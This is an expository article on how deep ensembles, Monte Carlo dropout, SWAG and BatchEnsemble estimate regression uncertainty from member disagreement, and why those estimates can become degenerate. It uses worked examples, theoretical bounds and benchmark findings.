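# Why deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and BatchEnsemble can give degenerate uncertainty estimates

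## What an uncertainty estimate in regression is, and when it is degenerate

Regression is the prediction of a number from other measurements, such as the price of a house from its size and location, or the deformation of a car bumper from the speed of an impact. A neural network for regression usually returns one number per input, with no indication of how far off it may be. Uncertainty quantification is the part of machine learning that tries to estimate this error, so that users can tell when to rely on a prediction and when to run a slower, more exact calculation.

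Many practical methods estimate uncertainty by comparing the predictions that several networks, or several sampled versions of one network, make for the same input. The methods treat differences between the predictions of these networks or versions, called members, as a sign of uncertainty. In a deep ensemble, the members share an architecture but start from different random weights and train separately. Monte Carlo dropout makes its members from one trained network by switching off randomly chosen units at each prediction. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) samples its members' weights from a Gaussian distribution fitted to weights from the last part of one training run. BatchEnsemble trains members that share most of their weights. These methods need very different amounts of computing resources, but they all calculate uncertainty from the predictions in the same way. When the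 members' predictions are nearly the same, the calculated disagreement is close to zero, even if the predictions are wrong.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

A network that minimises squared error learns a mean and nothing about the scatter around it. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, the paper that proposed deep ensembles for this purpose, therefore took up an older design in which the last layer has two outputs, a mean μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). Training treats the observed value y as a draw from a Gaussian with that mean and variance, and minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

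NLL = ½ log(2πσ²(x)) + (y − μ(x))² / (2σ²(x))

A lower NLL is better. The second term is large when the error is large compared with the predicted variance. The first term increases with the predicted variance, so predicting a huge variance everywhere also gives a poor NLL. For a given error, the NLL is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. For many training examples with similar inputs, the best predicted variance is therefore their average squared error, whatever the cause of the error.

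The variance output is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and would remain even with more data. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right function, and more data would reduce it. The division between the two depends on the model, and Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention: if a house-price model doesn't have location as an input, price differences between districts look like noise, but once location is added, the model can learn them.

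*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises a harder objection to defining epistemic uncertainty as the kind that more data reduces. In its example, all training inputs sit at X = 0, where the labels are coin flips. The label at X = 1 equals a hidden bit about which the data at X = 0 carry no information. More data from X = 0 never reduces the uncertainty at X = 1, but one observation at X = 1 removes it. The definition therefore holds only if "more data" includes data from places the training set never covered, which is often where users most want a warning.

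### Averaging over networks

Bayesian inference gives epistemic uncertainty a formal home. It starts from a prior distribution p(w) over the network's weights w, multiplies it by the probability p(D | w) that those weights assign to the training data D, and rescales the product into a posterior distribution p(w | D). Weights that explain the data well receive more probability. The prediction for a new input averages over all of them:

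p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral for a network of realistic size, so in practice people draw M weight settings from an approximate posterior and take the plain average of their M predictions. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) points out that a deep ensemble takes the same average, except that its weights come from M separately trained networks.

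"Empirical Bayesian" here refers to practical approximations of this sort, whose members stand in for draws from a posterior. Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles qualify. The 2026 text *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* describes them as hardly accepted as a Bayesian method, while the essay *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* argues that the usual grounds for excluding them would also exclude almost every popular approximation. In statistics, "empirical Bayes" has a separate meaning, which is estimating the prior from the data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, deep ensembles do this too. The prior they implicitly learn puts all its probability on the trained solutions, so it rules out every function that the training runs did not reach.

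### Splitting the total variance

Suppose that at some input member m outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and let μ̄ be the average of the M means. The combined prediction is an equal mixture of M Gaussians, and its variance splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average of the members' variances is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means, or spread, is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The equation holds for any mixture, but interpreting its two terms as aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be wrong. To obtain intervals and scores, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, and the figures below do the same.

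Suppose five members each output a variance of 0.09 and predict 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 for an input whose true value is 4.0. Their mean is 2.0 and their spread is (0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.004, so the total variance is 0.094 and the standard deviation is about 0.31. The error of 2.0 is about 6.5 standard deviations, which would almost never occur if the predicted Gaussian were correct. Five other members, each also with a variance of 0.09, predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their mean is also 2.0, so the error is the same, but their spread is 2.0.

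| | Members that agree | Members that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Error of the mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Average of the variances | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Spread | 0.004 | 2.0 |
| Total variance | 0.094 | 2.09 |
| Error in standard deviations | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| NLL | 21.0 | 2.2 |
| Average squared error of one member | 4.004 | 6.0 |

With an error of that size, no variance could bring the NLL below about 2.1, so the ensemble of differing members scores close to the best possible. Its members are individually worse, as the last row shows. Its advantage in NLL comes entirely from its larger variance.

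### Scores for a whole test set

A single input says little about the quality of an uncertainty estimate, so the usual checks use many inputs. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the mean. It runs from 1.40 to 2.60 for the members that agree, which misses the true value, and from −0.83 to 4.83 for those that differ, which contains it. Calibration error is the gap between the stated and actual coverage of the intervals, averaged over several levels, such as 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%.

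Lakshminarayanan and colleagues ran this check on a dataset of songs whose release year the networks had to predict. For five networks trained only on squared error, the variance was the spread of their predictions, and the 80% intervals contained only 20% of the true values. Networks that learned to output a variance were well calibrated. The same paper's benchmark on a power plant's output shows that ensembles with similar accuracy can have very different uncertainty estimates. Five networks without variance outputs had a root-mean-square error of 4.08 and an NLL of 35.78, while five networks with them had a slightly higher error of 4.11 but a much lower NLL of 2.79.

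In the same benchmark, increasing the number of spread-only networks from five to ten lowered the NLL to 22.04, so part of the problem is estimating a variance from only five predictions. A single network with a variance output reached 2.82. On test data that resembled the training data, nearly all of the improvement therefore came from modelling the noise rather than from disagreement between networks.

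Low coverage is ambiguous evidence because the spread between members does not estimate noise. An interval built from spread alone is likely to be too narrow wherever noise is substantial. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns against reading this spread as total uncertainty or as a calibrated error interval. Low coverage counts against the epistemic estimate only where noise is small or the aleatoric term already accounts for it.

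An uncertainty estimate can have good coverage and still be uninformative. Intervals of one fixed width, wide enough to hold 95% of the test values, have perfect average coverage but cannot distinguish a safe prediction from a dangerous one. An evaluation must therefore also check whether the spread rises where the errors rise. An estimate can pass this check and still have poor coverage. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that, on a learned model of a robot's dynamics, spread could rank errors properly while intervals that should have held 68.27% of the true values held 15.31%. Multiplying the spread by a constant can in principle correct it if it is too small by a constant factor, but not if it carries no information about where the errors are.

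### Measuring how much members differ

Functional diversity is the degree to which members differ in their predictions, as opposed to their weights. Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function, for example when one is made from the other by exchanging two hidden units along with their connections. For classifiers, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured diversity as the share of test inputs to which two networks assign different labels. They divided this share by 1 − a, where a is the accuracy of the sampled network, because the potential for disagreement is greater when a network makes more mistakes. A disagreement of 8% gives a score of 0.8 for a network with 90% accuracy and 0.2 for one with 60%.

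Regression has no class labels to compare, so the natural measure of functional diversity is the mean squared difference between two members' predictions, averaged over inputs and over all pairs. In the worked example it is 0.01 for the members that agree and 5.0 for those that differ. For M members, this measure equals 2M/(M − 1) times the spread, so in regression low functional diversity is equivalent to low spread.

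Classification has no such identity. If one classifier gives a label a probability of 51% and another gives it 99%, the share of differing labels counts them as identical, although their predicted distributions are far apart. In regression, the squared difference captures every discrepancy, but it depends on the units of the target, so it means little until it is compared with the size of the errors. Much of the best-known evidence on diversity comes from image classifiers, and applying a result about labels to regression requires an argument for why it should hold there.

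### The error that all members share

Let f(x) be the true function, and write each member's prediction as

μₘ(x) = f(x) + b(x) + eₘ(x)

where b is the average error of the members and eₘ is what remains for member m, so that the eₘ add up to zero. The mean prediction is f + b and its squared error is b². The spread is (1/M) Σ eₘ², because both f and b cancel when one subtracts the mean. Adding 10 to every member's prediction would leave the spread exactly as it was. In the example b is −2 for both ensembles, and only the individual parts differ.

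The average squared error of a single member is b² plus the spread, which gives the 4 + 0.004 and 4 + 2 in the last row of the table. Spread therefore measures how much averaging the members reduces squared error. The members' predictions alone do not determine the error that remains after averaging.

The Bayesian reason to expect spread to indicate error is that, under a correct prior and an exact posterior, the true function behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. Its expected squared distance from the mean of many members then equals the spread. This equality fails if the members come from a narrower distribution than the truth does, or from one centred in the wrong place. Spread may still indicate error in that case, because b and the eₘ may grow together on unfamiliar inputs, but whether they do is an empirical matter and can differ from task to task.

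Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) develop the argument for regression in *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. In their account, ensemble members can share an error because the network family may be unable to represent the true function, or because finite data and regularisation (the penalties that keep a network's fit smooth) may pull every member the same way. They expect the second source to matter more for flexible networks. They demonstrate the problem with a deep ensemble fitted to a one-dimensional function that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and is simple on the right, where noise is strong. The ensemble smoothed over the oscillations. Its spread stayed low there, and its aleatoric estimate rose far above the true noise.

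That displacement follows from the NLL, which is minimized when the variance output equals the average squared error. Where there are training data to expose the error, the variance output therefore settles at the true noise variance plus b². The total variance may then be about right even though the split between its two parts is wrong. This would not be noticeable from the intervals alone, but anyone using the spread to choose where to collect data would overlook the region that needs it. Away from the training data, the variance output cannot compensate in this way because it has not been trained on any targets there.

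All members of a deep ensemble train on one dataset, so their spread also leaves out the variation that a different sample would have caused. Jiménez and colleagues estimated the full variation by training ten networks on each of twenty simulated datasets, and found that a ten-member ensemble had a smaller spread. They advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds. The shortfall may often be modest. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separated the effects of resampling the data and of randomness in training, and found that training randomness, which an ensemble does capture, appeared to be the larger part. This finding concerns variance and does not reduce the error that the members share.

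The same split appears outside regression. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) divide the average member's avoidable loss into a "visible" portion, which ensembling recovers, and an "invisible" portion, which includes errors the members share. Both portions shrink as language models grow, and the invisible portion shrinks faster in every family they fitted. Shared error is therefore not a fixed fraction of the avoidable loss, and in that setting disagreement captures a larger fraction of the loss as models grow.

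Young shows that disagreement between ensemble members can be uninformative about epistemic uncertainty whether it is small or large. When predictors are trained across many datasets at once, training can drive every member to the same best average prediction. Disagreement then falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. In Young's experiments, the ensemble estimate dropped by three orders of magnitude while the true uncertainty stayed constant. If the members instead fit one fixed training set exactly, the spread at a new input equals α² times a quantity that depends on the inputs, where α sets the scale of the random initial weights. Doubling α therefore quadruples the spread, even though the data and the true function are unchanged.

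### Degenerate estimates

An uncertainty estimate is degenerate when the spread is near zero or does not rise where errors rise, however accurate the mean prediction is. Whether the spread is "near zero" is naturally judged against the squared error of the mean prediction, excluding noise, because a tiny spread is correct when the data leave no doubt and all the members are right. In the worked example, the spread is a thousandth of the squared error.

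A model with such an estimate can still be accurate, because accuracy is an average over the test set and depends on b, while the spread depends on the eₘ. For example, suppose the mean is off by 0.1 on 990 of 1,000 test inputs and by 2.0 on the other ten, with a spread of 0.004 and an average member variance of 0.09 throughout. The root-mean-square error is 0.22, which does not look alarming. Because the spread is the same on every input, it does not show which ten predictions to distrust. Those ten raise the average NLL from −0.21 to about zero, which is easy to overlook in a table of results. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports a similar case, in which ten networks with a mean error of 2.89% shared a bias, and their 95% bands contained 42.2% of the true values.

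Researchers disagree about how far a lack of functional diversity explains degenerate uncertainty estimates. Some blame methods that sample around a single trained network. Fort and colleagues argued that separate training reaches different functions and such sampling does not, and *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) still calls this a leading explanation for the success of deep ensembles. Others argue that separate training offers no lasting protection, because independently trained members can also converge to nearly the same function, especially as networks grow. A third group denies that disagreement between members is what makes an ensemble's uncertainty good, and holds that a single larger network can provide the same benefit.

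## The view that independent training gives diversity and sampling around one network does not

Training a neural network means searching for a place where the loss is low in a space with one dimension per weight. A large network has many such places. The low-loss region around a trained solution is called a basin, and a leading explanation links degenerate uncertainty estimates to the number of basins a method reaches.

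On this view, networks trained separately from different random weights end in different basins and compute different functions. These functions agree where the data constrain them and disagree elsewhere, and this disagreement makes the spread useful. Single-solution methods such as Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG draw all their members from around one trained network, so the members generalise in the same way and make the same mistakes. The best-known version of the argument is by Fort and colleagues, who supported it with measurements on image classifiers. The strongest recent statement is in the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, who write that dropout and SWAG produce members "confined to a single basin with high mutual similarity". They hold that such approximations systematically underestimate epistemic uncertainty, and that only methods that train several complete networks give the strongest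 uncertainty estimates.

This view combines two claims, that training networks separately gives diversity and that sampling around one network does not. Either could be true without the other, and both depend on how each method produces its members.

### The deep ensemble recipe

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give the following procedure for regression:

1. Build a network with a mean output and a variance output. Pass the variance output through a function that makes it positive, and add a tiny constant such as 0.000001 for numerical stability.
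2. Make M copies of the architecture, each with its own random initial weights. The recommended default is M = 5.
3. Train each copy on the whole training set by minimising the NLL, with the examples in a different random order for each copy.
4. Optionally, also train on slightly altered inputs, each shifted by about 1% of its range in the direction that increases the loss. This step, called adversarial training, smooths the predictions.
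5. For a new input, average the M means, and add the spread of the means to the average of the M variances.

Members of a deep ensemble differ only in their initial weights and the order of their data. Older ensembles often gave each member its own resampled dataset, a technique called bagging. A resampled dataset contains on average about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their results worse. They reasoned that a model with many local optima already gets enough variety from its random start. The loss has no term that rewards disagreement, so any diversity is a by-product of training. The paper leaves explicitly decorrelating the members to future work.

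### The Bayesian reading of ensembles

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one model in the chosen family is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines models and can do better when none of them is true. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that a deep ensemble is an approximate Bayesian average over several basins.

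One can see the force of this by dividing the Bayesian integral into basins:

p(y | x, D) ≈ Σₖ P(basin k | D) · p(y | x, basin k)

The last factor is the average prediction of the weights inside basin k. If all the networks in a basin predict nearly the same thing, one of them is enough to estimate that average. Five networks in five basins then estimate five terms of the sum, while a hundred samples from one basin estimate only one. An ensemble could therefore come closer to the Bayesian average than a method that samples from a single basin, even if that method has a stricter Bayesian derivation.

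The argument depends on functions differing more between basins than within them, and only measurement can show whether they do. The exact sum also weights each basin by its posterior probability, whereas an ensemble weights every member equally, by 1/M, and nothing ensures that training runs reach basins in proportion to those probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a modified recipe by Pearce and colleagues (2020) that brings the ensemble closer to posterior sampling by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior. They also cite a more rigorous link to variational inference by Wild and colleagues (2023), but still describe the ordinary recipe as lacking the formal justification of traditional Bayesian methods.

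### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. During training, it switches off each unit with a fixed probability, so that the network cannot rely on any one unit. Normally all units are on when the trained network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on:

1. Train the network with dropout before every weight layer and with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.
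2. For a new input, draw a random mask that decides which units are off, and compute the prediction.
3. Repeat this T times with fresh masks.
4. Report the mean of the T predictions. Their variance is the spread, and adding a constant noise variance gives the total.

The justification comes from variational inference, which replaces an intractable posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions q(w). In the dropout family, each weight matrix is a learned matrix M whose columns are randomly set to zero, and each column survives with probability p. Closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Making q as close as possible to the posterior is equivalent to minimising

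−E[log p(D | w)] + KL(q(w) ‖ prior)

where the expectation E is over random masks. The first term rewards fitting the data. Estimating it with one random mask per example gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The second term penalises departures from the prior, and it reduces approximately to weight decay. Anyone who has trained a network with dropout and weight decay has therefore already fitted an approximate posterior, and can obtain uncertainty estimates without retraining.

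Gal and Ghahramani call q highly multimodal, because every column is either zero or at its learned value. Two masked networks can therefore be far apart in weight space, so describing q as a cloud around one solution is slightly loose. Their predictions are similar partly because of the training loss. As with any set of members, the average squared error over the masks includes the spread of the predictions, so training directly penalises spread at the training inputs. The members of a deep ensemble also learn to agree on the training data, but away from it their separate weights leave them free to differ, whereas masked networks all use the same matrix M. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) concludes that the masks add diversity to the predictions but do not explore the parameter space well enough to represent the posterior, and that the approximation can fail,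 especially far from the training data.

### Osband's objection to dropout

In a linear model, one can calculate the dropout spread exactly. Let the prediction be f = Σ wᵢxᵢzᵢ/p, where zᵢ is 1 with keep probability p and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p keeps the average prediction at Σ wᵢxᵢ. Each zᵢ has variance p(1 − p), so

Var[f] = ((1 − p)/p) Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

With p = 0.9, one weight of 2 and an input of 1, the variance is (0.1/0.9) × 4, or about 0.44. The formula does not include the number of training examples, so if the fitted weight is 2, the variance is the same after ten examples as after ten million.

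In Bayesian linear regression, by contrast, with a noise variance of 1, a flat prior and N observations at x = 1, the variance of the prediction is 1/N. That is 0.1 for ten observations and one ten-millionth for ten million. Dropout's spread is about four times too large in the first case and more than four million times too large in the second. The members disagree too much here, which makes the estimate as uninformative about how much the model has learned as when they agree too much.

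In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) proved that, for a network of any architecture with a fixed dropout rate, duplicating the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. They concede that this is "somewhat contrived", but trace it to a real fault, which is that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

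They also studied a linear network in which d units estimate the mean of a random variable. If the mean prediction is μ, its standard deviation is μ√((1 − p)/(dp)). With p = 0.9 and a prediction of 2, the variance is 0.44 for one unit and 0.0044 for a hundred units, even though the data and mean prediction are the same. The standard deviation is also proportional to μ. With a hundred units, a predicted mean temperature of 20 °C would have a standard deviation of 0.67 degrees, while the same temperature expressed as 293 kelvins would have a standard deviation of 9.8. In practice, rescaling the target and adding a constant term that dropout never removes would eliminate most of this difference. The example still shows that the dropout spread measures the size of the terms in a sum, which need not be related to ignorance.

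Osband and colleagues studied agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one slightly better than the other, and each time picks the one that looks better in a single random sample from its posterior. With a sensible posterior, it makes the wrong choice less and less often. With dropout at a fixed rate, the probability of a wrong choice never falls below a certain level, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of choices. In an experiment on a small network with two hidden layers, dropout's uncertainty bands did not narrow as data accumulated, but the bands from an ensemble trained on resampled data did.

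Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) had already proposed a remedy in *Concrete Dropout*, which lets training choose the dropout rate for each layer. They agreed that a fixed rate is a "degeneracy", because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which it also needs to fit the data. The KL term in their training objective contains the entropy of the masks, which pushes the drop probability towards 0.5. This term's influence shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, so with more data the fit dominates and pushes the probability towards zero. An on/off mask has no useful gradient with respect to its drop probability, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation whose values lie mostly near 0 and 1.

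Gal and colleagues tested this on data from a noisy straight line, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned drop probabilities fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. This answers the objection that dropout gives the same uncertainty for a small dataset as for a large one. Osband and colleagues acknowledge the improvement but point out that nothing guarantees how quickly the estimate converges or how close it is to the exact posterior.

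Learning the dropout rate also does little to assign more uncertainty to the inputs that warrant it. In the linear model, the factor (1 − p)/p multiplies the spread at every input equally, so changing p widens or narrows all the intervals together. It cannot change how uncertain one input looks relative to another unless the weights also change.

### SWAG

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, take their members from the path that the weights follow late in training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. With a high, constant step size, or learning rate, the weights keep moving around a solution instead of settling. SWAG fits a Gaussian to this movement:

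1. Start from a trained network and continue SGD with a high constant learning rate.
2. After each pass through the data, record the weights θᵢ, and update running averages of the weights and of their squares.
3. After T records, take the average weights, θ_SWA = (1/T) Σ θᵢ, as the centre of the Gaussian.
4. Calculate the variance of each weight as the average of its square minus the square of its average. Place these variances on the diagonal of a matrix Σ_diag.
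5. For the last K records, store the deviation of the weights from their running average as a column of a matrix D. These columns give the low-rank covariance Σ_low = DDᵀ/(K − 1).
6. Draw each member from a Gaussian with mean θ_SWA and covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low).

The sampling formula is

θ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z₂

where z₁ contains one standard normal random number per weight and z₂ contains K of them. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the data, need those averages recalculated for every sample.

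The diagonal part varies each weight on its own, while the low-rank part varies many weights together along directions in which training moved them. A full covariance matrix for a million weights would have a trillion entries, but SWAG stores only K + 2 vectors of a million numbers each. The factor of one half is there because both parts already include the variance of the weights, and Maddox and colleagues also tried other scales. The method is still in use, for example in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025), which applies it to models of the forces between atoms.

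Maddox and colleagues show that earlier theory linking the noise of SGD to a posterior relies on assumptions that fail for deep networks, and they support the link with empirical evidence instead. For an image classifier, they found that the posterior within one basin was approximately Gaussian along the directions that SGD explored, and that SWAG matched its shape well. They claim to describe the local geometry of the posterior, so the limitation that advocates of the basin explanation attribute to SWAG is consistent with its inventors' own claim.

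A one-weight example shows that the width of the cloud may also be wrong. Suppose SGD estimates a mean by minimising ½(w − y)² with learning rate η, noise variance σ² and fresh random batches of B examples. The weight then fluctuates with variance ησ²/((2 − η)B), which is about 0.0053 for η = 0.1, B = 10 and σ² = 1. The exact posterior variance for N data points is 1/N, so the cloud has the right width only when N is about 190. As with dropout at a fixed rate, the width does not depend on the amount of data unless someone adjusts a setting to reflect it.

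### How a wide cloud of weights can give a narrow spread of functions

For small changes δ in the weights, a network is approximately linear in them:

f(x; θ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + g(x)ᵀδ

Here g(x) is the gradient, which lists how strongly the prediction at x responds to each weight. If the changes have covariance Σ, the spread at x is therefore

Var[f(x)] ≈ g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x)

For SWAG, this becomes

½ Σⱼ gⱼ²sⱼ² + (1/(2(K − 1))) Σₖ (gᵀDₖ)²

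where sⱼ² is the recorded variance of weight j and Dₖ is the k-th stored deviation. Weights can vary enormously without affecting the prediction at x, provided that they vary in directions at right angles to g(x).

If f = (w₁ + w₂)x and each weight has a standard deviation of 10, but the two always move by equal amounts in opposite directions, the variance of f is 100x² + 100x² − 200x² = 0. Every member computes the same function even though the weights vary widely. A covariance that ignored the correlation would give a variance of 200x², and SWAG, which averages a diagonal and a correlated part, would give about 100x². Approximate covariances can therefore make the variance too large as well as too small.

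Large networks allow such cancellation in many directions. A weight change δ stays in a low-loss region only if g(xₙ)ᵀδ is small at every training input xₙ. With a million weights and ten thousand training examples, this product is exactly zero at every training input for at least 990,000 independent directions. In the linear approximation, moving the weights in those directions changes no training prediction, and it hardly changes the prediction at any input whose gradient is nearly a linear combination of the training gradients.

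Each SGD step is a combination of training gradients, so in the linear approximation, without weight decay, the weights never move in a direction orthogonal to all of those gradients. An unfamiliar input may have a gradient that points partly in such directions. A useful method would show a large spread along them, but SGD tends not to explore them.

Suppose f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and all N training inputs are (1, 0). The data carry no information about w₂, and SGD leaves it at its initial value. Every set of weights that SWAG records has the same w₂, so the spread of its predictions at the unfamiliar input (0, 1) is exactly zero. Separate training runs start with different values of w₂ and keep them, so a deep ensemble has a positive spread there. The table gives the results for a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1 on each weight, initial weights with variance α², a fitted w₁ of 2, and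 the dropout and SWAG settings used above.

| | Spread at the familiar input (1, 0) | Spread at the unfamiliar input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1/(N + 1) | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 0 | α² |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.44 | 0.11 × w₂² |
| SWAG | 0.0053 | 0 |

This example illustrates the case for independent training, because different starting points preserve differences that training on the data does not remove, and a single run has only one starting point. Only the ensemble has the right ordering by design, although its spread at the unfamiliar input is correct only if α² equals the prior variance. Dropout also has a spread there, but its size depends on the arbitrary starting value of w₂. In a real network, units respond to many inputs and the gradients change during training, so SWAG's spread on unfamiliar inputs is rarely exactly zero.

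Weight decay removes this advantage in the same example, because it pulls w₂ towards zero in every run, whatever its initial value. After enough training, all three approximations have a spread of zero at (0, 1). Osband and colleagues found that an ensemble of small nonlinear networks can also lose its spread. They trained the ensemble from random starts on eleven points between −1 and 1, where the target was 5 at the last point and zero at all the others. The members fitted the data exactly and had almost no spread anywhere.

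### What dropout and factorised Gaussians cannot express

When weights are correlated, a distribution over them can be wide and still give precise predictions at the training data. A factorised Gaussian, also called a mean-field approximation, treats the weights as independent. Its predictions at the data are precise only if the relevant variances are small, which limits how uncertain it can be elsewhere.

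Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved theorems about this for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. They asked whether an approximation can be confident in two separate clusters of data and uncertain in the gap between them. For example, someone who has measured a material at low and high temperatures would want to know that predictions for temperatures in between are uncertain.

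With dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs, the answer is no. Once the first layer is fixed, the variance of the prediction is

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[wᵢ] · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var[b]

where aᵢ(x) is the signal entering hidden unit i, wᵢ is its output weight and b is the output bias. Each aᵢ is a linear function of x plus a constant, so each squared term is zero up to some point and then curves upwards. Such functions are convex, and so is their sum. A convex function between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 in both clusters, it can be at most 0.1 anywhere on the line between them.

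For a factorised Gaussian, the bound is slightly looser and holds only on certain lines, such as one that joins two clusters through the origin. Between these clusters, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each end, it can be at most about 0.14 at the origin. Neither bound depends on how the network was trained. Foong and colleagues note that a better optimiser, regulariser or prior cannot remove them. Learning the dropout rate cannot remove them either.

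The exact posterior does not have this limitation. On a two-dimensional problem with two clusters and 50 hidden units, Foong and colleagues compared dropout and the factorised Gaussian with two references for the exact behaviour. One was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approximates the true posterior closely, and the other was the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain in the gap between the clusters than near the data. Dropout and the factorised Gaussian were as confident in the gap as at the data.

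The impossibility results apply only to networks with one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues prove that, with two hidden layers, both families can approximate any continuous mean function together with any continuous non-negative variance function. The exception is dropout that also switches off input units, which at any depth cannot have a small variance at two points whose mean predictions are very different. Gal and colleagues found that learned drop probabilities for the input layer fell to essentially zero on all their standard regression datasets, so learning the rate seems to avoid this problem.

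Training may not find a good distribution even when the family contains one. In deeper networks, Foong and colleagues still observed similar overconfidence between clusters after ordinary variational training. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports more hopeful results. A factorised Gaussian showed little extra uncertainty between clusters with one hidden layer, but a significant amount with three layers of 100 units, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The experiment covered a wide range of relative weights for the prior and the data to find a good balance. For deep networks, the overconfidence is therefore a matter of degree and depends on tuning.

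These results support the conclusion that dropout can be badly overconfident, but they indicate that the cause is missing correlations between weights rather than the number of basins. The one-hidden-layer bound applies to the diagonal-only version of SWAG because that version is a factorised Gaussian. The bound does not apply to the full version, which has correlated weights, although it too stays in one basin.

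### What the benchmarks found

Early comparisons favoured ensembles, but in some the methods differed in more than diversity. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared five-member ensembles with published dropout results on ten regression datasets. On a building energy dataset, the ensemble had a higher root-mean-square error than dropout (2.09 against 1.66) but a better NLL (1.38 against 1.99). A yacht dataset showed the same pattern. However, the ensemble members estimated a separate noise variance for each input, while Gal and Ghahramani's dropout formula uses the same noise variance for every input. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison whether diversity or the noise model produced the better NLL.

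Tests on unfamiliar inputs are more relevant. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits, then tested them on letters. Adding members made the ensemble much less certain about the letters, while dropout remained highly confident about some of them regardless of the number of samples. *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (Pop and Fulop, 2018) used uncertainty to select which images to label next. Selecting with a single dropout network, sampled 100 times, gave a very unbalanced set of digits, and the most common classes were not the ones a fully trained model was uncertain about. Selecting with an ensemble of three ordinary networks led to more accurate classifiers, and an ensemble of three dropout networks did better still.

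In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) compared methods by calculating how many independently trained networks would achieve the same likelihood on test images. They first rescaled every method's confidence with a single constant fitted to held-out data, because otherwise the ranking could depend on that constant alone. Methods that stay in one basin soon stopped improving as samples were added, and dozens of their samples matched only a few independent networks. SWAG did clearly better than dropout. On three of the architectures, dropout was in most cases no better than a single ordinary network.

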